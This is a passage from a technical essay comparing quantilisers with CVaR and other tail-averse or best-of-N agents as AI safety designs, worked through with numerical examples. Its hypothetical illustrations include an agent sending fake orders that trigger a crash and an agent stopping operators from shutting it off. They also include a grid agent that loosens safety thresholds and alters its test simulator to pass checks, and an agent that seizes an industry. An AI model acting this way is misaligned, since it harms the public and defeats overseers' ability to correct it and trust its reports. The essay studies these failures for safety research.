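If the worst shortcuts have the highest scores, excluding those scores seems natural. Someone in the thread that Gillen replied to asks why a quantiliser should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

In the trading example, the first proposal works well. Leaving out the top 1% removes the fake orders, and the agent then chooses the researched trade 46% of the time and the volatile share 54% of the time. Its expected proxy utility is 8.9, slightly below the 0.1-quantiliser's 9.3, but it has no hidden cost, so the designers gain 8.9 instead of −0.7. Taking the 99th-percentile plan is even better, because that plan is the researched trade.

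But we know where the harm is in this example. Suppose again that the volatile share had a hidden cost of 20 and the fake orders had none. The agent that leaves out the top 1% would then have an expected hidden cost of 10.9, compared with the quantiliser's 9.8, and would earn less proxy utility. It spreads its probability over only 9% of γ, so it can make an action up to 11.1 times as likely as it is under γ, rather than 10 times. For a designer who knows only the average hidden cost under γ, cutting off the top lowers the expected score and weakens the guarantee.

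Leaving out the highest-scoring policies is right if the proxy becomes unreliable faster near the top than that average suggests. Gillen's generalisation bound has this form, and in some of his artificial examples the best probabilities leave out those policies because the estimates of their utility are too noisy. Even then, a commenter on his post argued, and Gillen agreed, the solution is always part of γ scaled up by a common factor.

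Another reply in the thread gives a practical version of the condition. Designers can safely remove edge cases at the 99.99th percentile if those cases cause almost all the disasters and the task needs only a 99th-percentile result, as stacking blocks does. Curing cancer, however, may require something that people hardly ever do.

If designers knew the exact distributions of the true utility and of the proxy's errors, they wouldn't need randomness. They could work out the best percentile and always take the action there. Gillen warns that small mistakes in those distributions can greatly change the answer.

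### Building one by sampling

No agent can rank every action if the actions are, for example, all the replies that a language model could write. It has to work from samples. Comments on a short forum introduction, *Explained simply: quantilizers*, describe a method that developers could use today:

1. Train a policy that you consider safe, such as a language model that imitates people. Its outputs take the place of γ.
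2. Draw many actions from it, score them with a reward model (a model trained to estimate quality), and find the score that the top fraction q of them reach.
3. Draw fresh actions until one reaches that score, and take it.

The last step needs 1/q draws on average. That is only ten draws when q = 0.1, but a billion when q is one in a billion, which is impractical, so the agent would need some form of search. A shorter variant draws a single batch of N actions and picks one at random from the best qN.

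An even simpler method, best-of-N sampling, takes the best action in the batch. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes it as the most widely used way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. Best-of-N also caps the reweighting, because it can choose an action a only if a is among the N draws, which has probability at most N × γ(a). Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most N times that of γ.

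Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a 0.1-quantiliser, and the theorem implies that its expected proxy utility cannot exceed the quantiliser's. In the trading example it is 8.1, compared with 9.3 for the quantiliser, because sometimes all ten draws are mediocre. The expected hidden cost is almost the same, 9.96 compared with 10.

Raising N has the same danger as lowering q. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N is open to reward hacking when the reward model matches true quality only on typical samples from the base policy, a condition close to Taylor's assumption about the proxy. The paper's method subtracts a penalty from the scores of untypical answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* keeps the scores but accepts or rejects samples in a way that limits the average squared factor by which probabilities change.

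Developers can also build a quantiliser through training. Carey ranked recorded human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to copy those in the top fraction. Gillen suggests fine-tuning a language model with an objective that rewards outputs above a threshold score and penalises departures from the original model. If the reward for clearing the threshold is all-or-nothing, the ideal result is exactly a quantiliser, but training needs a smoother reward.

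All of these methods weaken the guarantee somewhat. Carey notes that a trained quantiliser gets only samples from γ and approximates the probabilities Q(a), while the theorem assumes exact ones. The imitator in step 1 may also differ from the people it imitates. One commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* says that language models learn from a lot of fiction, which can distort their predictions of what a person would do. The hidden cost is then capped at 1/q times the imitator's, however large that is.

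The theorem also treats the whole task as one choice. An agent that quantilises each of many steps separately can far exceed the cap for the whole task, unless the costs of different steps are independent, as Vanessa Kosoy assumes in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*.

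## Why are the two confused, and what is the exact difference?

CVaR objectives and quantilisation are easy to confuse because both cut a distribution at a quantile and use one side of the cut, and both are meant to make an agent more cautious than a plain maximiser. A designer who sets "the fraction" to 5% could be building either a tail-averse agent, which uses CVaR, or a quantiliser. The same formula even gives both the CVaR of a loss and the average score of a quantiliser. Yet the two agents can behave very differently when they face the same list of actions.

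### How the confusion arises

The two are confused partly because their vocabulary overlaps. In statistics a quantile is a single number that marks a boundary, but Carey also uses the word for a slice, and describes a quantiliser as imitating the demonstrations in some "top q-quantile". Rockafellar calls CVaR the superquantile, a name intended for fields outside finance, where people already call value-at-risk a "quantile". *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users choose the quantiles at which a language model's rewards should improve, such as the low end, where the rare harmful answers lie. This method reshapes the distribution of the model's rewards, whereas a quantiliser draws at random from the top of a trusted distribution. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* also mentions agents that learn the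 quantiles of their returns and then optimise the mean as usual.

The cut-off fraction can mislead more seriously, because lowering α moves an agent away from plain maximisation, while lowering q moves it closer. Reducing the fraction from 10% to 1% for safety makes a CVaR agent more averse to bad luck, but it also makes the limit on a quantiliser's hidden cost ten times higher.

Sign conventions add to the confusion. Finance usually counts losses, so the worst 5% of days are at the top of the scale. The "average of the top 5%" can therefore refer to a bank's worst days or a quantiliser's best actions. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) cites Amazon's practice of optimising its cloud services for the 99.9% quantile, and notes that the same target is near the bottom of the scale if one counts rewards instead of costs.

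Risk-averse methods and quantilisers also get compared because both promise caution. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems so that extra money or computing power is worth less to them the more they already have. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader asked whether Thornley and MacAskill knew Taylor's paper on quantilisers. One of them replied that it was a cool idea, "similar in spirit" but different in a few important ways, one being that diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximising expected utility. He added that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

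The point about expected utility is right, because a quantiliser takes actions even when it has calculated that others on its list have higher expected utility, which no expected-utility maximiser does. An agent with diminishing marginal utility still maximises expected utility, but its utility rises more slowly as the amount of money grows. The objection about training is weaker for mild quantilisers, since Carey trained small ones by imitation and a developer can build one with q = 0.1 by sampling from a language model. It is stronger when q is tiny or when nobody has a base distribution worth trusting.

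CVaR did not come up in the exchange, and it differs from both proposals. It weights an outcome by its rank among the other outcomes, so a return of 20 counts only if it falls in the worst tenth. A footnote to Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* also distinguishes the paper's proposal from risk-averse reinforcement learning, the field CVaR objectives belong to. That field makes an agent averse to risk in its return, the score used in training, while the proposal concerns risk in resources.

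### One list of actions, three agents

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions available, all equally likely under the base distribution γ:

| Number of actions | Proxy utility | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 for certain | 0 |
| 98 | 20 for certain | 0 |
| 1 (the gamble) | 260 or −20, equally likely | 0 |
| 1 (the harmful action) | 100 for certain | 10,000 |

An expected-utility maximiser takes the gamble, which has an average of 120.

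A CVaR maximiser with α = 0.1 averages the worst tenth of each action's outcomes. The gamble's worst tenth is all −20, so its CVaR is −20. An action with a certain outcome has a CVaR equal to that outcome, so the harmful action ranks first with 100. The agent would make the same choice at any α below 0.875.

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 draws from the 100 actions with the highest expected proxy utility: the gamble, the harmful action and the 98 actions worth 20. It takes each with probability 1%.

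| Agent | Expected proxy utility | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from γ | 11.18 | 10 |
| Expected-utility maximiser | 120 | 0 |
| CVaR maximiser, α = 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 21.8 | 100 |

The CVaR maximiser gives up 20 points of average profit to avoid an even chance of losing 20, but this caution does not take the hidden cost into account. The quantiliser's designers still end up 78.2 worse off on average, while plain imitation would leave them slightly ahead. However, the quantiliser's expected hidden cost cannot exceed ten times that of γ, whereas the CVaR maximiser's is a thousand times that of γ.

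### Maximising a quantile of the returns

A quantile maximiser is different from a quantiliser, despite the similar name. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, the economist Marzena Rostek (2010) studied a decision maker who judges each option by one quantile of its utility and picks the option where that quantile is highest. A median maximiser, for example, picks the option with the highest median utility. The chosen level, τ, measures the decision maker's tolerance of downside risk, from τ = 0, where only the worst outcome matters, to τ = 1, where only the best does.

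On the list of 1,000 actions, a decision maker of this kind takes the harmful action if τ is 0.5 or lower, because the gamble's quantile is then −20. If τ is higher, the gamble's quantile is 260, so it takes the gamble.

This rule needs only a ranking of outcomes. Rostek considers this an advantage for choices among careers or exam grades, where any numerical scale would be arbitrary. But because it uses only the ranking, the rule, like VaR, does not account for the size of a loss, and Rostek advises against it where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

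In finance, maximising a low quantile means maximising value-at-risk. Gilbert and Weng turned this into a learning algorithm, which they tried on a simple model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the approach to neural-network policies. Its algorithm runs two updates at different speeds, one to estimate the quantile and one to improve the policy. All these agents are still maximisers, because they look for the policy that scores highest on a statistic other than the average, and they have no base distribution to constrain them.

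### Maximising the upper tail

Another objective resembles a quantiliser more closely because it averages the return over a policy's best outcomes (the upper tail). *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls it the optimistic CVaR. It suits problems such as scientific discovery, where an occasional exceptional result is worth more than a good average.

*Deep symbolic regression* (2019) applied the idea to finding a mathematical formula that fits a set of data. The policy proposes a batch of formulas and is updated using only the best-scoring fraction ε. The paper describes this as "essentially the opposite" of CVaR training, which learns from the worst fraction. *RSPO* (2025) similarly trains language models to maximise two measures that developers often use to judge them: the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and the best reward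 among k attempts. Standard training maximises the average reward of all attempts.

One can also build a quantiliser by sampling a batch and keeping the top fraction. The difference is that a quantiliser cuts once, from a fixed base distribution, while risk-seeking training uses the top fraction to change the policy, draws the next batch from the changed policy and cuts again. In an idealised version, where each round replaces the policy with its own top tenth, an action's probability can grow tenfold per round. Starting from γ in the example, the first round leaves 100 actions and the second leaves ten, so the harmful gamble has a probability of 10%. The third leaves only the gamble, which makes the agent the expected-utility maximiser.

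Best-of-N sampling and RSPO differ in the same way. Best-of-N does not change the model, while RSPO trains it so that the best of its k answers scores higher. A limit on one round of selection does not limit how much training can change the model in total.

### CVaR as a contest with an adversary

The exact relation between CVaR and quantilisation becomes visible when we write CVaR as a contest. Suppose that the agent has settled on a policy, so that each possible return has a fixed probability. An imaginary adversary now changes those probabilities to make the average return as low as possible. The adversary must obey a reweighting cap and can make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was. The lowest average the adversary can reach is the CVaR. As *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) writes it for rewards,

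CVaR at level α = min over ξ of E[ξR], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ (xi) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies each outcome's probability, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 ensures that the reweighted probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call this the dual form of CVaR and the set of permitted reweightings the risk envelope.

The policy in the earlier example has ten equally likely returns from −50 to 80. At α = 0.2, the adversary can make each return up to five times as likely, raising its probability from 0.1 to as much as 0.5. To minimise the average, it puts 0.5 on −50 and 0.5 on 0, which gives −25, the CVaR found earlier. At α = 0.25 the factor is four, so the adversary puts 0.4 on −50, 0.4 on 0 and the remaining 0.2 on 10. The average is −18, which also matches the earlier result. The third-worst return gets half weight because only 0.2 of the probability is left, so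 no special rule is needed.

The adversary's best strategy is to give the worst outcome its full allowance, then the next worst, and so on until the probability runs out. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) gives the resulting weights, which are 1/α inside the tail and 0 outside it. Only outcomes exactly at the boundary can have a weight in between.

Researchers use the dual form to protect agents against mistakes in their model of the world. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the cap as a limit on how far the probability of any outcome can rise. For example, an agent might train in a simulator that makes crashes too rare. If no run of the task is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the policy's real average return is at least its simulated CVaR at α = 0.1. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust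 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its training method on this connection. The protection does not cover events that have zero probability in the simulator, because multiplying their probability by ten leaves it at zero.

### The quantiliser's score as an upper-tail average

A quantiliser solves the same problem with the sign reversed. It starts from γ, multiplies the probability of each action by a factor w of at most 1/q, and chooses the factors to make the average proxy utility as high as possible:

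expected proxy utility of a q-quantiliser = max over w of E_γ[wU], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/q and E_γ[w] = 1

The subscript γ means that the average is over actions drawn from γ. The solution is again all or nothing, which defines a quantiliser, so the formula restates Taylor's optimality result.

It follows that a quantiliser's expected proxy utility is the average of U over the top fraction q of the base distribution. In symbols,

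E_Q[U] = (1/q) ∫ from 1−q to 1 of VaR_β dβ = −CVaR_q(−U)

where Q is the quantiliser's distribution and VaR_β is now the β-quantile of U across actions drawn from γ. In the example, the top tenth of γ has an average of (120 + 100 + 98 × 20)/100 = 21.8, the quantiliser's score.

Rockafellar's formula for losses makes the identity easy to see. He defines the superquantile of a loss as its average over the upper tail, and shows that this equals the highest expected loss under any distribution that obeys the cap. If we replace the loss with proxy utility and the original probabilities with γ, his formula gives exactly the quantiliser's score. The only change is in interpretation, since the upper tail now contains the best outcomes by proxy utility instead of the largest losses.

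The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula carries over as well. With the sign reversed, it is

E_Q[U] = min over η of { η + (1/q) · E_γ[max(U − η, 0)] }

Suppose η = 15 in the example. The 98 actions worth 20 exceed it by 5 each, the gamble by 105 and the harmful action by 85, for a total of 680. The average excess over all 1,000 actions is therefore 0.68, which gives 15 + 0.68/0.1 = 21.8. Any η from 10 to 20 gives the same result.

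The identity holds when actions are ranked by their average scores. If we instead ran every action in γ, pooled all the individual results and averaged the top tenth, we would get 21.95. That top tenth includes the gamble's wins of 260 but none of its losses. A quantiliser cannot reach this figure, because whenever it chooses the gamble it risks the losses too.

This identity is weaker evidence of a close relationship than it looks, because the mathematics that pairs a quantiliser with CVaR also pairs other agents, including a maximiser, with other risk measures. Rockafellar shows that every risk measure meeting a few basic conditions is a worst case over the distributions an adversary could choose, sometimes with a penalty for moving away from the original. Each measure has a counterpart in which an agent starts from γ and does the choosing. If the adversary can change nothing, the measure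 is the average loss, and the matching agent imitates γ. If the adversary can choose any distribution, the measure is the worst possible loss, and the matching agent is a maximiser over the actions in γ. If the penalty is based on KL divergence, the measure is the log-exponential loss, and the matching agent is like a language model whose developers penalise drift from its base model.

### Who does the reweighting

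The full problem of a CVaR agent has two layers:

max over all policies π of { min over ξ ≤ 1/α of E_π[ξR] }

The inner layer scores a single policy, and the outer layer picks the policy with the best score. The cap applies only to the adversary in the inner layer. The agent can choose any available policy, including one that always takes an action people hardly ever take. A quantiliser's problem has only one layer, and its cap applies to the agent itself:

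max over w ≤ 1/q of E_γ[wU]

This is why raising the two fractions has opposite effects. Raising α towards 1 weakens the adversary until the agent is a plain maximiser, while raising q towards 1 weakens the agent until it only imitates.

It also explains why only the quantiliser needs to randomise. For a fixed η, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for CVaR is an ordinary average over outcomes, so tossing a coin to choose between two actions gives a value halfway between theirs, which cannot exceed the higher one. Since this holds for every η, the mixture cannot have a higher CVaR than the better action. In a single choice, a CVaR agent can therefore always do as well by taking one action with certainty, whereas a quantiliser that took one action with certainty would usually break its cap.

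Taylor's second derivation of the quantiliser also has an adversary, which makes the two ideas look alike again. That adversary controls the hidden cost attached to each action, whereas CVaR's adversary can change how likely outcomes are but not the value U assigns to them. The harmful action in the example returns 100 every time, so its average is 100 however its outcomes are reweighted. Its worst case is therefore as good as its average case, and the hidden cost never enters the CVaR calculation.

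| | CVaR agent | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution it cuts | Returns of each policy | Base actions, ranked by proxy utility |
| End that matters | Worst fraction α | Best fraction q |
| Who reweights | An imaginary adversary, by at most 1/α | The agent, by at most 1/q |
| Limit on the agent's policy | None | No action more than 1/q times as likely as under γ |
| Base distribution | Not needed | Needed |
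| Error it guards against | Bad outcomes likelier than the model implies | Harm missing from the score |

### Moving the hidden cost

Suppose instead that the gamble has the hidden cost of 10,000 and the sure 100 has none. The expected-utility maximiser still takes the gamble and now incurs the whole cost, while the CVaR maximiser avoids it by taking the sure 100. The CVaR maximiser still rejects the gamble because of the recorded loss of 20, and would do so whether the hidden cost were zero or a million.

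The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is 100 in both versions. (If it ranked actions by CVaR, the gamble would drop out of its top tenth, but the quantiliser would still choose a harmful sure 100 with a probability of 1%.) The quantiliser would do worst if one of the actions worth 20 had the hidden cost, because both maximisers would avoid that action and the quantiliser's expected hidden cost would still be 100. If one of the actions worth 10 had it, none of the three would do any harm.

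The designers do not know which version they face. If they know only that γ has an average hidden cost of 10, the worst case is 100 for the quantiliser and 10,000 for either maximiser, because all of the hidden cost may come from the one action that the maximiser is certain to take.

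## Why can a tail-averse agent still optimise as hard as it can?

A tail-averse agent is a maximiser with a different score. It compares every policy it can find and takes the one with the highest CVaR, however narrow the lead and however strange the policy. At α = 0.05, the five plans of the trading example score as follows:

| Plan | Average profit | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 2 | 2 |
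| Index fund | 5 | −10 |
| One volatile share | 8 | −84 |
| Researched trade | 10 | 9 |
| Fake orders that set off a crash | 40 | 40 |

Ranking by CVaR moves the volatile share from third place to last and the bonds from last to third. The fake orders stay first, so the tail-averse agent sends them, just as the ordinary maximiser does.

### More options never lower the best score

If an agent gains new options and its old ones stay just as good, it can still follow its old plan, so its best attainable score cannot fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this result for expected value, in a discussion of why computing power, money and human cooperation are useful for many goals. The reasoning doesn't depend on the score being an expected value, so it also applies to CVaR.

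*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar point about information. Free information never removes a gamble from an agent's list, because the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have done anyway. (A tail-averse agent that recalculates its CVaR after each piece of news can still lose by learning more, because it may abandon the plan that scored best at the start.)

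Both results are idealisations. Acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a reaction, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* insists that the evaluation should include such effects. A tail-averse agent gives them extra weight if they make its worst returns worse. But if the agent can gain more power easily and safely, CVaR gives it no reason not to. A quantiliser, by contrast, never takes a new option that has zero probability under its base distribution, however well the option scores.

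### Tossing a coin does not help

In a one-off choice, as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula showed, a tail-averse agent gains nothing by randomising. The same formula gives a stronger result, that CVaR is convex in the distribution of outcomes. If the agent takes policy A with probability λ and policy B otherwise, then

CVaR(mixture) ≤ λ · CVaR(A) + (1 − λ) · CVaR(B)

The two sides can differ because the best trial boundary η can be different for A and B, while the mixture has to use one η for both.

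A mixture of two policies can have a lower CVaR than either policy alone. Suppose A returns 50 for certain, and B returns 40 with probability 0.1 and 60 otherwise. At α = 0.2 both have a CVaR of 50. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it gets 40 with probability 0.05, 50 with probability 0.5 and 60 with probability 0.45. The worst fifth of these outcomes averages 47.5, which is the mixture's CVaR.

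The loss arises because the imaginary adversary can reweight everything that is random, including the coin. In the example, it makes the coin choose A three times out of four and makes B return 40 the rest of the time. In Taylor's derivation of the quantiliser, by contrast, the adversary sees the agent's probabilities but cannot influence which action the agent draws, so randomising protects the agent.

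Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, study this property for a large family of decision rules that includes CVaR. They contrast spreading money over two investments, which reduces variability, with choosing between them at random, which increases it. Take the two independent loans from earlier, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. At α = 0.05, each has a CVaR of −80. Choosing one of them by coin toss leaves the CVaR at −80, but putting half the money into each raises it to about −52. A tail-averse agent may therefore look moderate because it holds a little of everything, but it chooses that mix because it scores best.

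The result also holds for some repeated choices. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) proves that an agent using dynamic CVaR, which applies the measure at every step, can find a best policy that never randomises. It also notes that other risk measures can favour randomising. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example in which the agent scores each option by the worse of two CVaR-based tests, where lower scores are better. Two options both score 1.4, one because it does badly on the first test and the other because it does badly on the second. Tossing a coin between them lowers the score to 1.2. Designers who want a tail-averse agent to randomise would therefore have to change the measure, and even then the agent would randomise only where doing so improved its score.

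### When results are certain

If a policy gives the same return every time, its CVaR equals that return at every α. Rockafellar makes this a basic condition on any measure of risk.

An agent that is certain of the result of every policy therefore acts exactly like an ordinary maximiser. Neither lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 nor replacing CVaR with another risk measure that meets Rockafellar's condition changes this.

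An agent that maximises CVaR also behaves much like one that maximises the mean when it is nearly certain what each policy will return. Suppose no policy ever returns more than 1 point below its own mean. Each policy's CVaR then lies between its mean and 1 point below it, so the policy with the highest CVaR has a mean within 1 point of the best available. More generally, the gap between the two agents shrinks as returns become less random, because CVaR is never further below the mean than the standard deviation times √((1 − α)/α). At α = 0.05, that is about 4.4 standard deviations.

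A tail-averse agent may therefore look cautious partly because it can't predict outcomes. Without a forecast, the agent in the trading example refuses the volatile share because it might lose 84. If the agent had a perfect forecast each morning and judged each day separately, it would buy the share on a good day, when the share offers 100 for certain. A maximiser with the same forecast would do the same.

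Greater capability need not make the two agents behave alike in every task. No agent can predict everything, and people's reactions in particular may stay uncertain however capable the agent is. A capable agent might also find profitable gambles that a weaker one would miss. But greater capability can make the two behave alike in some tasks, so designers who rely on randomness to keep a tail-averse agent cautious may lose that safeguard as the agent gets better at prediction.

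### A cap that rises with the agent's power

A tail-averse agent ignores differences among its good returns, because raising a return that is already above the boundary of the worst fraction does not improve the policy's CVaR. This makes the agent look like one that stops at "good enough".

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows where the resemblance ends. The shortfall max(η − R, 0) equals η − min(R, η), so the expression for CVaR becomes

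(1/α) · E[min(R, η)] − ((1 − α)/α) · η

For any fixed η, the second term is the same for all policies, so the agent maximises its average return with each return capped at η. This is the idea behind return capping. But the agent chooses η together with the policy, and at the optimum η is the VaR of the chosen policy, so the cap rises if a stronger policy becomes available.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and can run one of three plans, each with two equally likely results. A rival agent's score counts paperclips only up to a fixed cap of nine.

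| Plan | Paperclips | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Boundary η | Average, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 8 or 12 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 80 or 120 | 80 | 80 | 9 |
| Seizing a whole industry | 800 or 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 9 |

If only the workshop is available, both agents run it. When the factory becomes possible, both switch to it. When the third plan becomes possible, the tail-averse agent switches again, but the agent with the fixed cap would gain nothing by switching.

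This pattern doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because multiplying every return by ten also multiplies every CVaR by ten and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged. A tail-averse agent therefore favours going from 80 to 800 as strongly as it would favour going from 8 to 80 if every return were a tenth the size.

A fixed cap does not guarantee modest behaviour. The capped agent is indifferent between the factory and the seizure, so it might pick either. A small penalty on resource use would make it choose the factory, but its designers would have to include that penalty in the score.

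### Paying more for reliability

Tail aversion can also strengthen an agent's drive to control its surroundings. Suppose a task pays 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the chance of failure. The mean return is 100 × (1 − p). The CVaR is 100 × (1 − p/α) if p is below α, and 0 otherwise. For α = 0.1, this gives:

| Chance of failure | Mean return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 |
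| 20% | 80 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 0 |
| 5% | 95 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 99 |

Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 1% raises the mean by 4 points and the CVaR by 40. If a safeguard made this cut but lowered every outcome by 30 points, an ordinary maximiser would refuse it, because its mean return would drop from 95 to 69. The tail-averse agent would accept it, because its CVaR would rise from 50 to 60. When the failure rate is below α, any further reduction raises the CVaR by 1/α times as much as it raises the mean.

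Above that failure rate, the tail-averse agent has the weaker incentive to reduce failure. Cutting failure from 50% to 20% adds 30 points to the mean but nothing to the CVaR, so the tail-averse agent would give up nothing to achieve it. Both scores rise by 100 points between certain failure and certain success, but the CVaR rises only as failure falls from 10% to zero. The tail-averse agent therefore has the stronger incentive only when it already succeeds most of the time, as a highly capable agent often would.

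Whether this is dangerous depends on what causes the remaining failures. If the cause is a worn part, the agent buys a spare. If the remaining 5% is the chance that its operators will switch it off, the agent gains from stopping them, and a tail-averse agent would sacrifice up to ten times as much to do so. CVaR does not distinguish between reducing failure by making a vaccine cold chain reliable and reducing it by making a system nobody can turn off, unless the score does.

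Tail aversion does not always favour a bid for control, because the bid could fail. If resisting its operators raised the agent's overall chance of failure from 5% to 8%, its CVaR would fall from 50 to 20. Tail aversion would then give the agent more reason to avoid the attempt, whereas it gives more reason to make one if control is the more reliable route.

### Bounded utility and satisficing

The incentive to reduce small chances of failure also came up in an older debate about agents with limited goals. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that wants nine paperclips. If its utility stops rising at nine, Armstrong writes, the agent will "obsessively count the ones it has already". It is never quite sure that it has nine, and each recount makes it slightly surer.

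A tail-averse agent can make more checks against failure than an agent that maximises its mean payoff. Suppose success is worth 9 and failure 0, and both agents start with a 10% chance of failure. Each check reduces the remaining chance of failure tenfold and lowers the payoff by 0.001. The agent that maximises its mean stops after three checks, when the chance of failure is 0.01% and a fourth check would gain it only 0.00081, less than the 0.001 it would lose. For a tail-averse agent with α = 0.1, the fourth check is worth 0.0081, so it makes that check and then stops.

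The tenfold incentive therefore leads to only one more check. If extra checks quickly become less useful and the score includes all their downsides, tail aversion makes little difference. If the downsides fall on other people and the score leaves them out, neither agent has a reason to stop checking while any chance of failure remains. The main danger then comes from this omission, which tail aversion does not correct.

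Armstrong proposed a less demanding agent, a satisficer whose target is an *expected* total of nine paperclips. It could stop once it was 90% sure it had made ten. But he objected that such an agent can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser, since a maximiser of the same utility does at least as well on average unless other agents penalise it for being one.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

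Another commenter compared Armstrong's satisficer with an agent that caps the number of paperclips it counts in each outcome and then takes the average. The satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The capped agent would prefer nine paperclips for certain, and so would a tail-averse agent. Both handle long-shot gambles sensibly, but the capped agent is already maximising its capped average, and the tail-averse agent is already maximising CVaR. A tail-averse agent designing a successor would want it to maximise CVaR too, since a successor that maximised the mean might take gambles whose worst outcomes are poor.

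*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the argument beyond maximisers. Suppose one choice leads to a single outcome and another keeps two other outcomes open. If we assign three different utilities to the three outcomes in every possible way, reaching the best outcome requires the second choice in two-thirds of the assignments, so an agent that wants the best outcome will usually keep more options open. The paper proves similar tendencies for satisficers that choose at random among the options above a threshold, and for agents that merely favour better outcomes.

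When outcomes are certain, the result for maximisers applies directly to tail-averse agents. However, the result is based on counting possible utility functions, and designers do not pick theirs at random. It gives a reason to expect many goals to favour keeping options open, but it does not show that a particular agent will seek power.

### Hidden costs at every α

CVaR depends only on the distribution of returns. Each policy can have the same distribution of returns in two worlds, even if the best-scoring policy causes a disaster in one of them that the score leaves out. The agent then picks the same policy in both worlds. Changing α may change which policy it picks, but the choice will still be the same in both. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst return that can occur, which is still 40 for the fake orders.

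CVaR heavily penalises disasters that are almost certain. Rockafellar describes a lottery with a 99% chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of winning $1. The result is almost certain, but the risk is close to $1,000,000, so CVaR gives the lottery a terrible score. If the million dollars were someone else's and the score left them out, CVaR could not take the loss into account.

Marklund and colleagues give an example of a hidden cost in a task where reliability matters. An agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent these shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid then has fewer outages but a serious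 risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Tail aversion could make this plan more attractive. Suppose the grid normally has 10 outages a year, but 40 in one year out of twenty, when extreme weather sets off many shutdowns. The average is 11.5. With looser thresholds, the agent expects 2 outages every year, which would prevent 9.5 outages on average and 38 in the worst 5% of years. If a grid-wide blackout counts as a single outage, adding a small chance of one hardly changes either figure.

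A tail-averse agent will avoid a hidden cost when it happens to accompany a recorded loss. For example, if damage to the car is recorded but danger to other people is not, the agent will still avoid reckless driving because it risks both. Designers can benefit from this connection where it exists, but lowering α does not create it.

### Does the catastrophe theorem cover tail-averse agents?

In the catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the agent chooses the policy with the highest *expected* proxy reward. The theorem as stated is therefore about ordinary maximisers, and the paper does not discuss CVaR.

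The theorem concerns how much information about the designers' true preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to be safe. For example, suppose each policy leads to a single outcome with certainty, and circumstances make about one outcome in a million attainable. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. The designers cannot know in advance which one that will be, so the ranking must be reliable for roughly its first million entries. The paper compares these entries to a contingency plan.

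The general result has the form

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that an agent aiming for any one outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. D is a KL divergence that measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value an agent achieves by optimising an arbitrary reward function, with an allowance for variance.

The bound depends heavily on the numbers. If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the value from optimising an arbitrary reward is about 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. The proxy would need at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is small compared with modern training data. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. In their grid example, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

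The result depends heavily on two assumptions. What is attainable must give no information about what the designers want, and the true rewards of different outcomes must be independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not at all between them. The paper leaves more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

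When every policy has a certain outcome, as in the simplified case, a tail-averse agent makes the same choices as the agent in the theorem, so the theorem already covers it. In random environments, the proof can be extended in four steps that the paper does not itself take:

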